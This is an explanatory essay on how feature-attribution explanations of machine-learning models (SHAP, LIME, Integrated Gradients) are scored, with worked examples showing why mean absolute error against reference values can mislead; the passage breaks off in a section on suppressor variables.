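# Scoring feature-attribution explanations: why the metrics disagree and why error against reference values misleads

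## What is a feature attribution, and what could it mean to score one?

A feature attribution is a vector with one number for each input, or feature, of a machine-learning model. Each number represents how much that feature contributed to one prediction. Researchers call this kind of explanation local because it covers a single case rather than the model's general behaviour. Banks, hospitals and fraud teams use models that nobody can understand by reading them, and attribution is one of the most common ways to find out what a prediction was based on.

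Suppose a model predicts that a loan applicant has a 30 per cent risk of default, against 10 per cent for the average applicant. An attribution might divide the 20-point difference into +15 for existing debt, +9 for a recent missed payment and −4 for income. The sign shows whether a feature raised or lowered the predicted risk, and the size shows by how much. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) also use lending to introduce attributions in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, where the numbers show how influential each feature was for one specific applicant. In the United States, a creditor who turns someone down is legally required to send a notice with the principal reasons. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) report in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that researchers have proposed generating these notices with algorithmic explanation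 methods, in which case a wrong attribution would give the applicant the wrong reasons.

### Where the numbers come from

There are dozens of attribution methods, and a handful of them dominate the literature on scoring.

LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) switches off random subsets of the features, records the model's output for each altered input, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to the inputs closest to the original. The coefficients of that linear model are the attribution. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, starts from the model's average prediction, brings the features in one at a time, and credits each with the change it makes, averaged over all possible orders. The gradient is the slope of the output with respect to each feature at the given input. Occlusion replaces one feature,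 or one patch of an image, with a neutral value and records how far the output drops.

Integrated Gradients scores each feature by averaging the output's slope with respect to that feature along a straight line from a chosen starting input to the actual input, then multiplying by the feature's change between the two. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method to fix a fault in plain gradients, which it illustrates with a function of one variable. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient assigns x an attribution of zero, even though x is the only reason the output is 1 rather than 0.

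Apart from the plain gradient, all of these methods need some way to determine what the model would output if a feature were absent. Most models don't accept missing values, so another value has to replace the feature's own. The simplest way to choose a replacement is to use a baseline, a fixed set of input values that represents absence. For object recognition, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image, for which the prediction is neutral. For the loan, the baseline might be the average applicant.

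More generally, a value function gives a number v(S) for every subset S of the features, namely the model's output when only the features in S are available. *InstaSHAP* (2025) reviews the three most popular ways to handle the features outside S. If income is missing from the loan application, an analyst can plug in the baseline income, average the model's output over incomes drawn from all applicants (the marginal version), or average it over incomes drawn only from applicants who match this one on the other features (the conditional version). Conditional draws avoid absurd combinations, such as a huge mortgage on almost no income, but the analyst has to estimate the conditional distribution. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out that this distribution is typically unknown.

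Once v is fixed, the Shapley value of feature i is its average marginal contribution over all orders in which features can enter:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here N is the set of all n features. The bracket is what feature i adds when the features in S are already present, and the fraction is the probability that exactly those features come before i in a random order. The formula comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint cost or payoff among players. Computing the values exactly requires v for all 2ⁿ subsets, more than a million for twenty features, so SHAP software usually estimates them or uses the structure of a particular type of model.

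Shapley proved in 1953 that no other division meets four conditions at once: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never adds anything gets nothing, and the shares of a combined game are the sums of the shares in its parts. This theorem, which people often cite as a reason to trust SHAP, takes the value function v as given. Sundararajan and Najmi catalogue the value functions researchers have used with it, find that they yield very different attributions, and conclude that uniqueness is meaningful here only after someone has chosen v.

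### One function, two answers

A model small enough to work through by hand shows how far correct methods can diverge. Let

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+2x_1x_2$$

with the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). The output is 3 at the input and 0 at the baseline, so there is a change of 3 to explain.

To compute the Shapley values, we set absent features to their baseline values. This gives v(∅) = f(0, 0) = 0, v({1}) = f(1, 0) = 1, v({2}) = f(0, 1) = 0 and v({1, 2}) = f(1, 1) = 3. If x₁ enters first, it adds 1 and x₂ then adds 2. If x₂ enters first, it adds 0 and x₁ then adds 3. Averaging over the two orders gives x₁ a value of (1 + 3)/2 = 2 and x₂ a value of (2 + 0)/2 = 1.

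Integrated Gradients needs the slopes, which are 1 + 2x₂ for x₁ and 2x₁ for x₂. On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) both features equal α, with α running from 0 to 1, so

$$\int_0^1(1+2\alpha)\,d\alpha=2,\qquad \int_0^1 2\alpha\,d\alpha=1.$$

The plain gradient uses the same slopes at the input itself, where they are 3 and 2. Single-feature removal (occlusion applied to tabular data) also gives 3 and 2, because setting x₁ to 0 lowers the output from 3 to 0, and setting x₂ to 0 lowers it from 3 to 1.

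| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum | What the numbers measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 2 | 1 | 3 | Average change when the feature enters, over both orders |
| Integrated Gradients | 2 | 1 | 3 | Slope accumulated on the way from the baseline |
| Gradient | 3 | 2 | 5 | Slope at the input |
| Single-feature removal | 3 | 2 | 5 | Drop in output when one feature goes and the other stays |

None of these rows contains a mistake. They differ because the methods treat the term 2x₁x₂ differently. This term contributes 2 and needs both features, so removing either feature removes the whole term. Single-feature removal therefore counts it twice, and the total comes to 5. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients give each feature half of it. A linear model would have no such term, and all three methods would give each feature its coefficient times its distance from the baseline.

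Only (2, 1) adds up to the output change, a property called completeness. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives the size and sign of an attribution their meaning. Sundararajan and colleagues think it is clearly desirable when the model's numeric score matters, for example in setting insurance premiums. But completeness is a weak constraint, because (3, 0) and (0, 3) also satisfy it, and nobody would defend (0, 3).

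The methods in the table also agree in pairs partly because of the example chosen. At the input (2, 1), the gradient is (3, 4) but removal gives (6, 4). Shapley values and Integrated Gradients differ for the function min(x₁, x₂). With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to x₁, while Shapley values attribute half to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, concede that preferring one of these results to the other seems "somewhat subjective".

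LIME can give either answer or one in between, depending on how heavily it weights nearby inputs. With equal weights on the four on-and-off combinations of the two features, its linear fit has slopes (2, 1). If each removed feature halves a combination's weight, the slopes become roughly (2.33, 1.33), and they approach (3, 2) as the weight falls more steeply with each removal.

Changing the baseline to (1, 0) changes the numbers again. The Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both become (0, 2), since x₁ is the same at the baseline and the input, and the output rises by only 2. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) works through a similar case with f = x₁x₂ and calls it disagreement without error. Each vector is a correct answer to a different question about the same prediction.

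### What a score might measure

Scoring an attribution requires deciding what makes one good. In most of the literature, the first criterion is faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does for a given input. Shanklin and colleagues give the example of a clinician who checks whether a model's diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. An unfaithful explanation could lead that clinician to rely on the diagnosis for the wrong reasons.

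Applying the definition to (2, 1) and (3, 2) shows that it is incomplete. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) offers a more testable version: a faithful attribution predicts, within some tolerance, the effects of a stated set of interventions on the input, and the model's training must have covered the altered inputs. If the interventions remove one feature at a time, (3, 2) predicts both drops exactly, while (2, 1) is off by 1 each time. If the intervention removes both features together, the output falls by 3, as (2, 1) implies, while (3, 2) wrongly implies a fall of 5. No two numbers could predict all three drops, because they would have to be 3 and 2 and also sum to 3. Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is a shared requirement that leaves important choices open, and this small model is an example.

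An explanation is plausible if it matches what people expect, whether or not it reflects what the model does. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate LIME with a flu prediction in which sneezing and headache count in favour and the absence of fatigue counts against. A doctor would probably find that sensible, but the doctor's approval is evidence about medicine and only weak evidence about the model. Ribeiro and colleagues also mention a dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the outcome. If a model relied on the ID, a faithful attribution would look ridiculous. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out more generally in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that people and models can reach the same prediction in different ways, so agreement with human judgment is evidence only of plausibility.

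Stability means that similar inputs receive similar attributions. It can conflict with faithfulness. The flat-topped function described earlier has a slope of 1 just below x = 1 and 0 just above it, so the gradient changes abruptly between two nearly identical inputs. That change is correct if the user wanted to know the slope. Conversely, a method that gave every loan applicant the same attributions would be perfectly stable but worthless.

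An attribution can also be scored on its usefulness to a person, which might mean helping them catch a bad prediction, repair a model or decide a case better. An attribution can be accurate in every entry and still not be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues observe that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly to a prediction, no user can reasonably be expected to understand why the model made it, even if they can see every weight.

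Researchers put numbers on these qualities in three broad ways:

- They compare the attribution with a reference attribution, a vector that they treat as correct, often by taking the mean absolute error between the two.
- They use a perturbation metric, which changes or removes inputs and compares the model's response with what the attribution implies.
- They run a human study and record what people do, or what they report, with the explanation in front of them.

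Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, used all of these on explanations for risk models. They computed the squared error against a heavily sampled SHAP reference and tracked how the model's uncertainty grew as they removed the top-ranked features. They also measured the accuracy, speed and confidence of analysts reviewing cases, and how clear the analysts found the explanations.

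Comparison with a reference, which looks like the most straightforward of these, requires a set of values to treat as correct. If those are the Shapley values of the two-feature model, the gradient is off by 1 on each feature, even though it is computed correctly. For the models that matter in practice, it is hard to see who could supply the correct values. Lundberg and Lee remark that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. People turn to attributions when the model is too complicated for that and they don't already have a correct explanation to use as the reference.

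Zhou and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with X-rays. Suppose a cancer centre prints a small timestamp on its images and a general hospital does not. A network trained on both may learn to rely on the timestamp instead of the tissue. Analysts use attribution methods to discover such shortcuts, so on natural data they have no list of shortcuts to score the methods against. If an attribution highlights the corner of the image, either the model or the method may be at fault. Sundararajan and colleagues found that none of the empirical tests they could think of distinguished faults in the model from faults in the method, or either from the side effects of altering the data.

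Full knowledge of the model would remove that uncertainty, but it would not determine a single correct attribution. We know everything about the function x₁ + 2x₁x₂, for example, but its correct attribution still depends on what the numbers are supposed to measure.

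## What does mean absolute error against reference values measure, and what does it miss?

Suppose an analyst has decided what an attribution's numbers should measure and already has a reference attribution that is right. Few analysts are in that position, but the assumption isolates one problem: how to score the distance between an estimate and its reference. The usual answer is the mean absolute error (MAE). Olsen (2023), in *Precision of Individual Shapley Value Explanations*, calls it a common criterion. For N cases and d features, it is

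$$\text{MAE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\bigl|\phi_j(x^{(i)})-\hat\phi_j(x^{(i)})\bigr|$$

where φ is the true Shapley value of feature j in case i and φ̂ is the estimate. The inner sum averages the size of the errors within one case. The outer sum averages the results over all cases.

MAE is appealing because it is zero only when every contribution is exactly right, and an overestimate on one feature can't cancel an underestimate on another. It is also in the units of the model's output, so if the model predicts probabilities, an MAE of 0.01 means the contributions are off by one percentage point on average.

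Researchers who build estimators commonly use mean absolute error (MAE) to evaluate them. *Using Shapley Values and Variational Autoencoders to Explain Predictive Models* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2022) reports that an earlier team used MAE to show that modelling the dependence between features gives more precise Shapley values than assuming independence, at least when the dependence is moderate or strong. Absolute errors are also convenient in proofs. *Accelerating Shapley Explanation via Contributive Cooperator Selection* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2022) presents an estimator designed to minimise the summed absolute error. For each feature, the estimator considers only the few other features that interact with it most. Ignoring any other feature adds an error with a known upper bound, so the total error is at most the sum of these bounds.

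### Different explanations with the same score

Suppose the reference values are (0.40, 0.30, 0, 0). The estimates (0.50, 0.20, 0, 0) and (0.30, 0.40, 0, 0) are each off by 0.10 on the first two features, so both have an MAE of (0.10 + 0.10 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.05. Both also add up to 0.70, as the reference does, so both would pass a completeness check. But the first estimate only exaggerates the top feature's lead, while the second puts the wrong feature on top. A lender who had to name the main reason for refusing a loan would get it right with the first estimate and wrong with the second. Mean squared error (MSE), which averages the squares of the errors, is also the same for both, at 0.005.

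Doubling every value in the reference (0.40, 0.30, 0, 0) gives (0.80, 0.60, 0, 0), which has the right order and proportions but an MAE of (0.40 + 0.30)/4 = 0.175. An explanation of (0, 0, 0, 0) has the same MAE. This tie occurs for any reference, because twice a number is as far from that number as zero is. MAE can therefore give the same score to an explanation that correctly shows which features matter, and in what ratio, and to one that shows neither.

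MAE hides sign errors in the same way. In the earlier loan example, income contributed −4 percentage points to the predicted risk. Estimates of −9 and +1 are both off by 5 points, but with −9 the applicant would be told correctly that their income helped, though not by how much, while with +1 they would be told wrongly that it counted against them.

### What a low error guarantees

For a single case, a low MAE does limit how wrong the order can be. Write e_a and e_b for the errors on two features a and b, and suppose that a's reference value exceeds b's by a gap g. The estimated gap is then g + e_a − e_b, which is at least g − |e_a| − |e_b|. The absolute errors of all d features add up to d × MAE by definition, so the estimated gap is at least g − d × MAE. The two features are therefore certain to keep their order if

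$$\phi_a-\phi_b> d\times\text{MAE}.$$

The MAE alone can't give a stronger guarantee, because the entire error might fall on these two features. Lowering a by half of d × MAE and raising b by the same amount closes a gap of exactly d × MAE. The total stays the same, so requiring completeness wouldn't strengthen the guarantee.

In the four-feature example, d × MAE is 0.20 and the gap is only 0.10, so an MAE of 0.05 is compatible with both orders. An MAE below 0.025 would have guaranteed the correct order. The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of features grows. If the loan model had 30 features, an average error of one percentage point would guarantee the order of two features only if they were more than 30 points apart, but the whole difference to be explained was 20 points. Existing debt (+15) and the missed payment (+9) are 6 points apart, so the MAE would have to be below 0.2 points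 to guarantee their order.

That is the worst case, and typical cases are probably much better. If all 30 features were off by 0.01, a gap above 0.02 between two features would be enough to guarantee their order. But the MAE is the same whether the error is spread evenly over 30 features or concentrated on the two being compared.

A similar bound applies to signs. A contribution is certain to keep its sign if its size exceeds d × MAE. If the estimate and the reference have the same total, it only needs to exceed half of that, because the positive and negative errors must then cancel.

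### Zeros, units and the number of features

If we add 96 more features to the example, all with a reference value of 0, the all-zero explanation still has a total error of 0.70, but its MAE falls from 0.175 to 0.007 because the average now runs over 100 features. An estimate that gets both important features exactly right but is off by 0.01, up or down, on each of the other 98 has an MAE of 0.98/100 = 0.0098. The all-zero explanation therefore has the better MAE, although the other estimate clearly shows which two features matter.

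Blank explanations occur in practice. Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, set the weights of 14 neural networks by hand so that each network detects a particular group of atoms in a molecule. In one detection task they illustrate, four of the explanation methods returned blank explanations.

This pull towards zero arises because the median of a set of values minimises the average absolute distance to them, whereas the mean minimises the average squared distance. Suppose a feature contributes 0.5 in four cases out of ten and nothing in the other six, and an estimator can't tell these cases apart. If it always returns 0, its average absolute error is 0.20. If it always returns the mean, 0.2, the error is 0.24. The mean has the lower average squared error, 0.06 against 0.10. So anyone who tunes an estimator on MAE risks getting zeros for features that matter only in a minority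 of cases, such as a past bankruptcy in a credit model.

MAE also depends on the units of the model's output. An MAE of 500 for a house-price model in dollars becomes 0.5 if the output is in thousands of dollars. For a classifier, an analyst can explain either the probability or the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and no fixed factor converts one MAE into the other, because the attributions explain different functions.

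Mean absolute error (MAE) depends on the number of features, even when the model and the data stay the same. *MotionBench-XAI* (Papillon, Cornelis and Miolane, 2026) scores explanations of models that process movement, heart signals and sound. It can divide a recording of someone walking into 4 time windows, 17 joints, or 68 joint-window combinations, and attribute the prediction to any of these. The paper warns that absolute errors are comparable only within one such division. For example, if the true contributions are all non-negative and add up to 0.70, a blank explanation (all zeros) has an MAE of 0.175 with 4 windows and about 0.010 with 68 combinations.

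Rescaling the error helps only partly. Olsen considers dividing each prediction's error by the distance between that prediction and the average prediction, but the result grows without limit as the distance approaches zero. Dividing the summed absolute error by the summed absolute reference values avoids this unless every reference value is zero. A blank explanation then scores 1, whatever the units and the number of features, so a score above 1 means that an estimate is worse than a blank one. But the doubled vector also scores 1, and the estimate that reverses the order still scores no worse than the one that exaggerates the lead.

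### What the average over cases hides

An MAE of 0.01 over 250 cases could come from an error of 0.01 in every case, or from errors of 0.005 in 240 cases and 0.13 in the other ten. The d × MAE guarantee depends on the error in the individual case, so an average over cases supports almost no claim about any one person's explanation.

Olsen looked for a pattern in these individual errors. Olsen simulated 1,000 training cases with eight correlated, normally distributed features, fitted a flexible regression model with interactions, and explained its predictions for 250 new cases. Because the distribution that generated the data was known, Olsen could compute the true conditional Shapley values to any desired precision.

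The estimators that correctly assumed a normal distribution had the lowest average errors. But most estimators produced outliers, and the same test cases caused large errors whichever estimator Olsen used. These were the cases furthest from the centre of the training data. Olsen finds this unsurprising, since an estimator has few examples there to learn how the features depend on each other.

The errors were also larger when the prediction was far from the average, because the Shapley values add up to the difference between the two. Estimates for a prediction close to the average can be poor relative to the small true values and still hardly affect the overall MAE.

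All of this comes from simulated data with a single cluster, where "distance from the centre" makes sense, and Olsen cautions that the same measure wouldn't suit data with several clusters. Still, Olsen reports similar results in the related experiments, and the explanation is ordinary statistics, so the pattern is probably general. It is an awkward one for users, because an unusual applicant or patient is often exactly the person whose prediction someone wants explained. (Averaging can conceal a difference between groups of people in the same way.)

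### Does a low error bring the right order in practice?

The worked vectors prove only that lower error does not guarantee a more accurate ranking of features. Three studies provide different kinds of evidence on whether this mismatch occurs with real estimators.

Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, ran Shapley estimators on the same texts and changed only the random seed. They explained a language model's classification of 500 restaurant reviews and 500 sentence pairs, with five seeds each. They used KernelSHAP, which fits a weighted regression to the model's output on random subsets of the words, and Shapley Value Sampling, which averages each word's contribution over random orders. The table gives their results for the reviews. Rank correlation is 1 when two runs rank the words in the same order and about 0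 when the rankings are unrelated.

| Estimator and number of samples | Rank correlation between runs | Top-5 words in common | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 | 0.16 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 | 0.37 | 2.45 | 0.03 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 | 0.63 | 3.73 | 0.01 |
| Shapley Value Sampling, 25 | 0.84 | 3.41 | 0.01 |

KernelSHAP with 25 samples has the lowest squared error in the table but almost no agreement about the order of the words. On average, two runs shared fewer than one of their top five words. On the sentence pairs, its MSE was 0.01 with both 25 and 8,000 samples, but its rank correlation was 0.06 with 25 and 0.76 with 8,000. Small attribution values would produce this pattern, because two vectors with all entries near zero are close together whatever order the entries are in.

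Yang and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.41 between MSE and rank stability on the reviews, with p < 0.05, but call it not significant. The "<" is probably a slip for ">", because the five rows of the table give a correlation of about −0.42 and a p-value of about 0.49. With only five points, a correlation would have to exceed 0.88 in size to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so this one is very weak evidence either way, and the individual rows are much better evidence.

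The MSE in this study appears to compare the runs with one another, not with a reference. If so, it measures repeatability, and the study shows that runs with similar values can produce different rankings. It doesn't directly show that this happens with estimates close to the truth.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compared SHAP's estimates with exact Shapley values. They trained decision trees on six public datasets with yes/no features and converted the trees into logical circuits, for which exact Shapley values are feasible to compute. SHAP's values never matched the exact ones, so the researchers compared how the two ranked the features. SHAP ranked all the features correctly in 113 of 3,200 cases, or 3.53 per cent, and all 113 came from two of the six datasets.

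This figure sounds worse than it is, because ten features form 45 pairs and a case fails if even one pair is in the wrong order. In about 70 per cent of the cases, at most eight pairs were wrong. Interchangeable features also have equal Shapley values, so if the count treats a broken tie as an error, the slightest noise will cause failures. And because a count of wrong pairs doesn't show how large the errors were, we can't tell whether small errors put the pairs in the wrong order or the errors were large. The study is a good reason not to treat a full SHAP ranking as exact, but it is weaker evidence about MAE.

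The most direct test is in Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification*, because they computed exact Shapley values and scored the same estimators in two ways. One score was MSE. The other measured how well an estimator identified the k features with the highest Shapley values. (They rank by signed value, whereas many users rank by size.)

KernelSHAP and an estimator called Stratified SVARM took the top two places on both scores, but in opposite order. The comparison between the researchers' own method, CMCS, and ApproShapley, an older method that adds features in random orders, is more revealing. For the same number of model evaluations, the expected MSE of CMCS is in theory (d + 1)/d times that of ApproShapley, where d is the number of features. With 14 features, that is about 7 per cent higher. Their measured MSEs were close, as this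 predicts, yet CMCS was significantly better at identifying the top features.

The reason follows from the derivation above, where the order of a and b depended on the difference e_a − e_b. Its variance is

$$\text{Var}(e_a-e_b)=\text{Var}(e_a)+\text{Var}(e_b)-2\,\text{Cov}(e_a,e_b).$$

For unbiased estimators like these, the expected MSE depends only on the variance of each estimate. CMCS draws one random subset of features per round and uses it to measure every feature's contribution, so chance errors tend to push the estimates in the same direction and partly cancel in comparisons between features. In the small example, (0.50, 0.40, 0, 0) has the same MAE of 0.05 as the reversed estimate, but both of its errors are upward, so it preserves the order of the first two features and the gap between them.

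So the choice between estimators can depend on the score, although in these experiments the two best estimators stayed near the top on both scores.

### When MAE is the right score

MAE works well for comparing estimators of one fixed quantity, the purpose that made it popular. If every estimator is tested with the same model, cases, features and value function, the problems with units and feature counts don't arise. A small enough MAE also guarantees the correct ranking: when d × MAE for a case is below the smallest gap between any two features, the features must be in the right order, so the top-k features are correct for every k. In Yang and colleagues' table, KernelSHAP's squared error and rank stability improve together from 200 samples upwards.

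Mean absolute error is also the natural score when the magnitudes themselves matter. With insurance premiums, for example, a perfect ranking with every amount doubled would be useless. Magnitudes also matter to an analyst who reports only contributions above some threshold. Olsen similarly says that practitioners who only want a rough ranking of the important features can be less careful than those who use the values in further analysis. In three cases that Olsen plotted, most of the estimators picked out the truly influential features.

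A feature's global importance is often computed as the average absolute value of its attributions over many cases. The error in that average can't exceed the feature's own mean absolute error (MAE) over the same cases, because the absolute values of two numbers never differ by more than the numbers themselves do. A low MAE for the feature therefore guarantees an accurate global importance, even when some individual explanations are bad.

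Without the true Shapley values nobody can compute MAE, but for conditional Shapley values there is a substitute called MSE_v. It relies on a fact that Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *shapr*, use to build estimators: the value v(S) is the single number with the smallest expected squared distance from the model's output, given the features in S. An analyst can therefore score an estimate v̂(S) by its squared distance from the actual output f(x), averaged over cases and subsets. In expectation, for any given subset,

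$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(x)-\hat v(S))^2\mid x_S\bigr]=\text{Var}\bigl(f(x)\mid x_S\bigr)+\bigl(v(S)-\hat v(S)\bigr)^2.$$

The variance term is the same for every estimator, so a lower MSE_v indicates better estimates of v, even when the true v is unknown. In a later simulation study by the four researchers who wrote the 2022 autoencoder paper, MSE_v had a roughly linear relationship with MAE. But because the variance term is unknown, MSE_v can rank estimators without showing how close any of them is to the true v. It also measures error in v, not in the attributions computed from it, and like MAE it is an average over cases.

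### Scoring the order instead

If order is what matters, scoring it directly seems sensible. The table applies several common scores to the reference (0.40, 0.30, 0, 0). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen relevant feature outranks a randomly chosen irrelevant one, with ties counting half. It needs a yes/no label for each feature, so here the two features with non-zero reference values count as relevant.

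| Explanation | MAE | Rank correlation | Pearson correlation | Top feature right? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.20, 0, 0) | 0.05 | 1 | 0.94 | Yes | 1 |
| (0.30, 0.40, 0, 0) | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.92 | No | 1 |
| (0.80, 0.60, 0, 0) | 0.175 | 1 | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| (0.50, 0.40, 0.10, 0.10) | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.175 | Undefined | Undefined | Tie | 0.5 |

Every column gives some clearly different explanations the same score. Rank correlation ignores size, so it can penalize a serious error very little and a trivial one heavily. Suppose that, out of 100 features, two matter and the other 98 have tiny but distinct reference values. Swapping the two important features lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.99999. Getting those two right and reversing the other 98 lowers it to −0.88, although a user would much prefer this second explanation.

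Near-ties are a related problem. If the reference is (0.26, 0.25, 0.25, 0.24), the estimate (0.24, 0.25, 0.25, 0.26) has a rank correlation of −1, the worst possible, but an MAE of only 0.01, which is the more sensible score here.

Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. It uses the values themselves, but adding a constant to all the values in a set doesn't change the score. The explanation (0.50, 0.40, 0.10, 0.10) therefore gets a perfect score even though it credits two features that do nothing. Subtracting a constant can turn zeros into negative contributions, also without lowering the score.

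Papillon and colleagues report one minus the Pearson correlation, where 0 is perfect, alongside the absolute error because the correlation score doesn't grow or shrink with the number of features. Some of their artificial data imitate the regular rhythm of walking, so every time window holds the same information and the windows' true contributions are nearly equal. For one estimator, the correlation score was 0.87 when the features were time windows and 0.22 when they were joints. They conclude that time windows were meaningless features for such data, which seems right. But when the reference values are nearly equal, the correlation depends on tiny differences between them, so a score of 0.87 needn't mean that the estimated contributions were far off.

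Top-k overlap focuses on the features a user will probably look at, but the score depends on k. The reversed estimate scores 0 for k = 1 and 1 for k = 2. If features are ranked by magnitude, an explanation with every sign flipped also scores 1. Near-ties are also a problem here. With a reference of (0.40, 0.30, 0.299, 0) and k = 2, an estimator that selects the 0.299 feature instead of the 0.30 one scores 0.5 for a trivial mistake.

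Kolpaczki and colleagues therefore use a score that accounts for the size of the mistake. The score is the smallest margin ε such that every selected feature's true value is at most ε below the k-th highest true value, and every omitted feature's is at most ε above it. ε is 0.001 for the trivial mistake and 0.10 when the reversed estimate names the wrong top feature.

AUROC can't distinguish between the first four explanations in the table, because the labels record only whether a feature is relevant, not how much it contributes. It is also undefined when all the features are relevant or none is. Matuszek and colleagues had molecules of both kinds. They excluded those that consist entirely of the group of atoms to be detected. For those without the group, they instead checked that no atom's attribution was an outlier among the others. A blank explanation passes that check, which is reasonable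 when there is nothing to find, but a method that returns blank explanations for every molecule passes it too.

A user cannot tell from any of these scores whether a particular ranking is reliable. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024) address this problem in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*. They argue that the ranking often matters more in practice than the values. For example, a scientist with a model of genetic disease risk will choose the highest-scoring genes for further study. But SHAP and LIME rely on random sampling, so a second run may rank different genes highest.

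Their test treats each score as an estimate with a known margin of sampling error. It checks whether the top feature is significantly above all the others, then whether the next is significantly above the rest, and so on until a comparison fails. The result is a number K such that the top K ranks are all correct with a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent. They also provide algorithms that keep sampling until the top K features pass. These need a modified test, because checking for significance after every batch and stopping at the first success leads to errors more often than the nominal rate.

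Unlike an average error, this statement applies to a single case, and it requires no reference values. It assumes that the estimates are unbiased, roughly normal and independent of each other, although Goldwasser and Hooker found the tests somewhat conservative in practice when the estimates were mildly correlated. It covers only sampling error. If the value function is wrong for the user's question, more sampling will make the wrong ranking more stable.

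## Where do reference values come from, and what are they true of?

So far we have assumed that the reference attribution is correct. In practice, researchers usually take it from one of four sources: the rule that generated a synthetic dataset, the weights of a model simple enough to read, the parts of the input that people mark as important, or exact Shapley values. All four can be accurate, but they describe different things, and some don't describe the model at all. A high error counts against an attribution method only if the reference and the attribution were meant to describe the same thing.

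### The rule behind synthetic data

Researchers who generate their own data know which features determine the outcome, because they wrote the rule. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) describes one such dataset, in which each case has ten random features and the probability of the outcome depends only on the squares of the first four. Researchers usually train a model on such data, explain its predictions, and check whether the explanations single out the features that the rule uses.

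An attribution describes the model, not the rule behind the data, and a model can predict well without following that rule. For example, an outcome might equal x₁, while a second feature x₂ nearly duplicates x₁. The two features have mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.98. A model that predicts (x₁ + x₂)/2 is wrong by (x₂ − x₁)/2, whose variance is (1 + 1 − 2 × 0.98)/4 = 0.01, so it explains 99 per cent of the variance in the outcome. Such models are common because fitting methods that penalise large weights tend to split the weight between near-duplicates.

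For the input (1, 1), an attribution that is faithful to the model is (0.5, 0.5), measured relative to the average case. The planted rule gives the reference (1, 0), so the faithful attribution has an MAE of 0.5. An attribution of (1, 0) would have an MAE of 0, a perfect score, even though it is wrong about the model.

Akhavan Rahnama calls this the blame problem: when an explanation scores badly, we can't tell whether the explanation method or the model is at fault. One illustration is a neural network trained on several clusters of points, each with its own relevant features. For one cluster, the horizontal feature has a reference importance of zero. But the trained network's nearest decision boundary separates that cluster from its neighbours along this feature, so an explanation that accurately described the network's behaviour would score worse.

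Checking the model's accuracy helps a little, because a model that predicts badly certainly hasn't learned the rule and researchers can discard it. High accuracy isn't enough, as the near-duplicate example shows, unless the features are unrelated to each other. If they are unrelated, a model that fits almost perfectly must have nearly the same outputs as the rule across the whole range of the data, and the two will have nearly the same Shapley values in most cases. Their gradients could still differ a lot, because two curves can stay close together while one of them oscillates. Features in real data are related, however, and Akhavan Rahnama objects that tests on synthetic data provide little evidence of how explanation methods perform on complicated datasets.

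Synthetic data can also supply reference values that describe the model. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish the features responsible for the outcome in the data from those that influence the model's prediction. They want reference values for the features that influence the prediction, even if the model relies on a spurious pattern. They extend an earlier framework that uses artificial pictures of birds made of separate parts, such as a beak and wings. The researcher removes one part, runs the model again, and takes the drop in its output as that part's reference value. Removing a wing from a photograph would leave a hole or a guessed fill that might itself affect the model, but the researcher can draw an artificial bird without the wing.

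This avoids the blame problem, since the reference comes from the model's own responses. But the reference is itself an attribution, produced by single-feature removal. For the earlier function x₁ + 2x₁x₂, the correct Shapley values would have an MAE of 1 against it. A high error shows that an attribution fails to predict what happens when one part is removed. This is a serious failing if the method is meant to predict that, but not a failing at all if it is meant to divide the total among the parts.

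### Suppressor variables

A feature's importance in the data can differ from its importance in the model, even when the model has learned the rule perfectly. Suppose a clinic weighs patients with their clothes on and wants to predict body weight from two features, the scale reading and the weight of the clothes. The best possible model subtracts the weight of the clothes from the reading, so it relies on both features, even though we may assume the weight of the clothes is unrelated to body weight.

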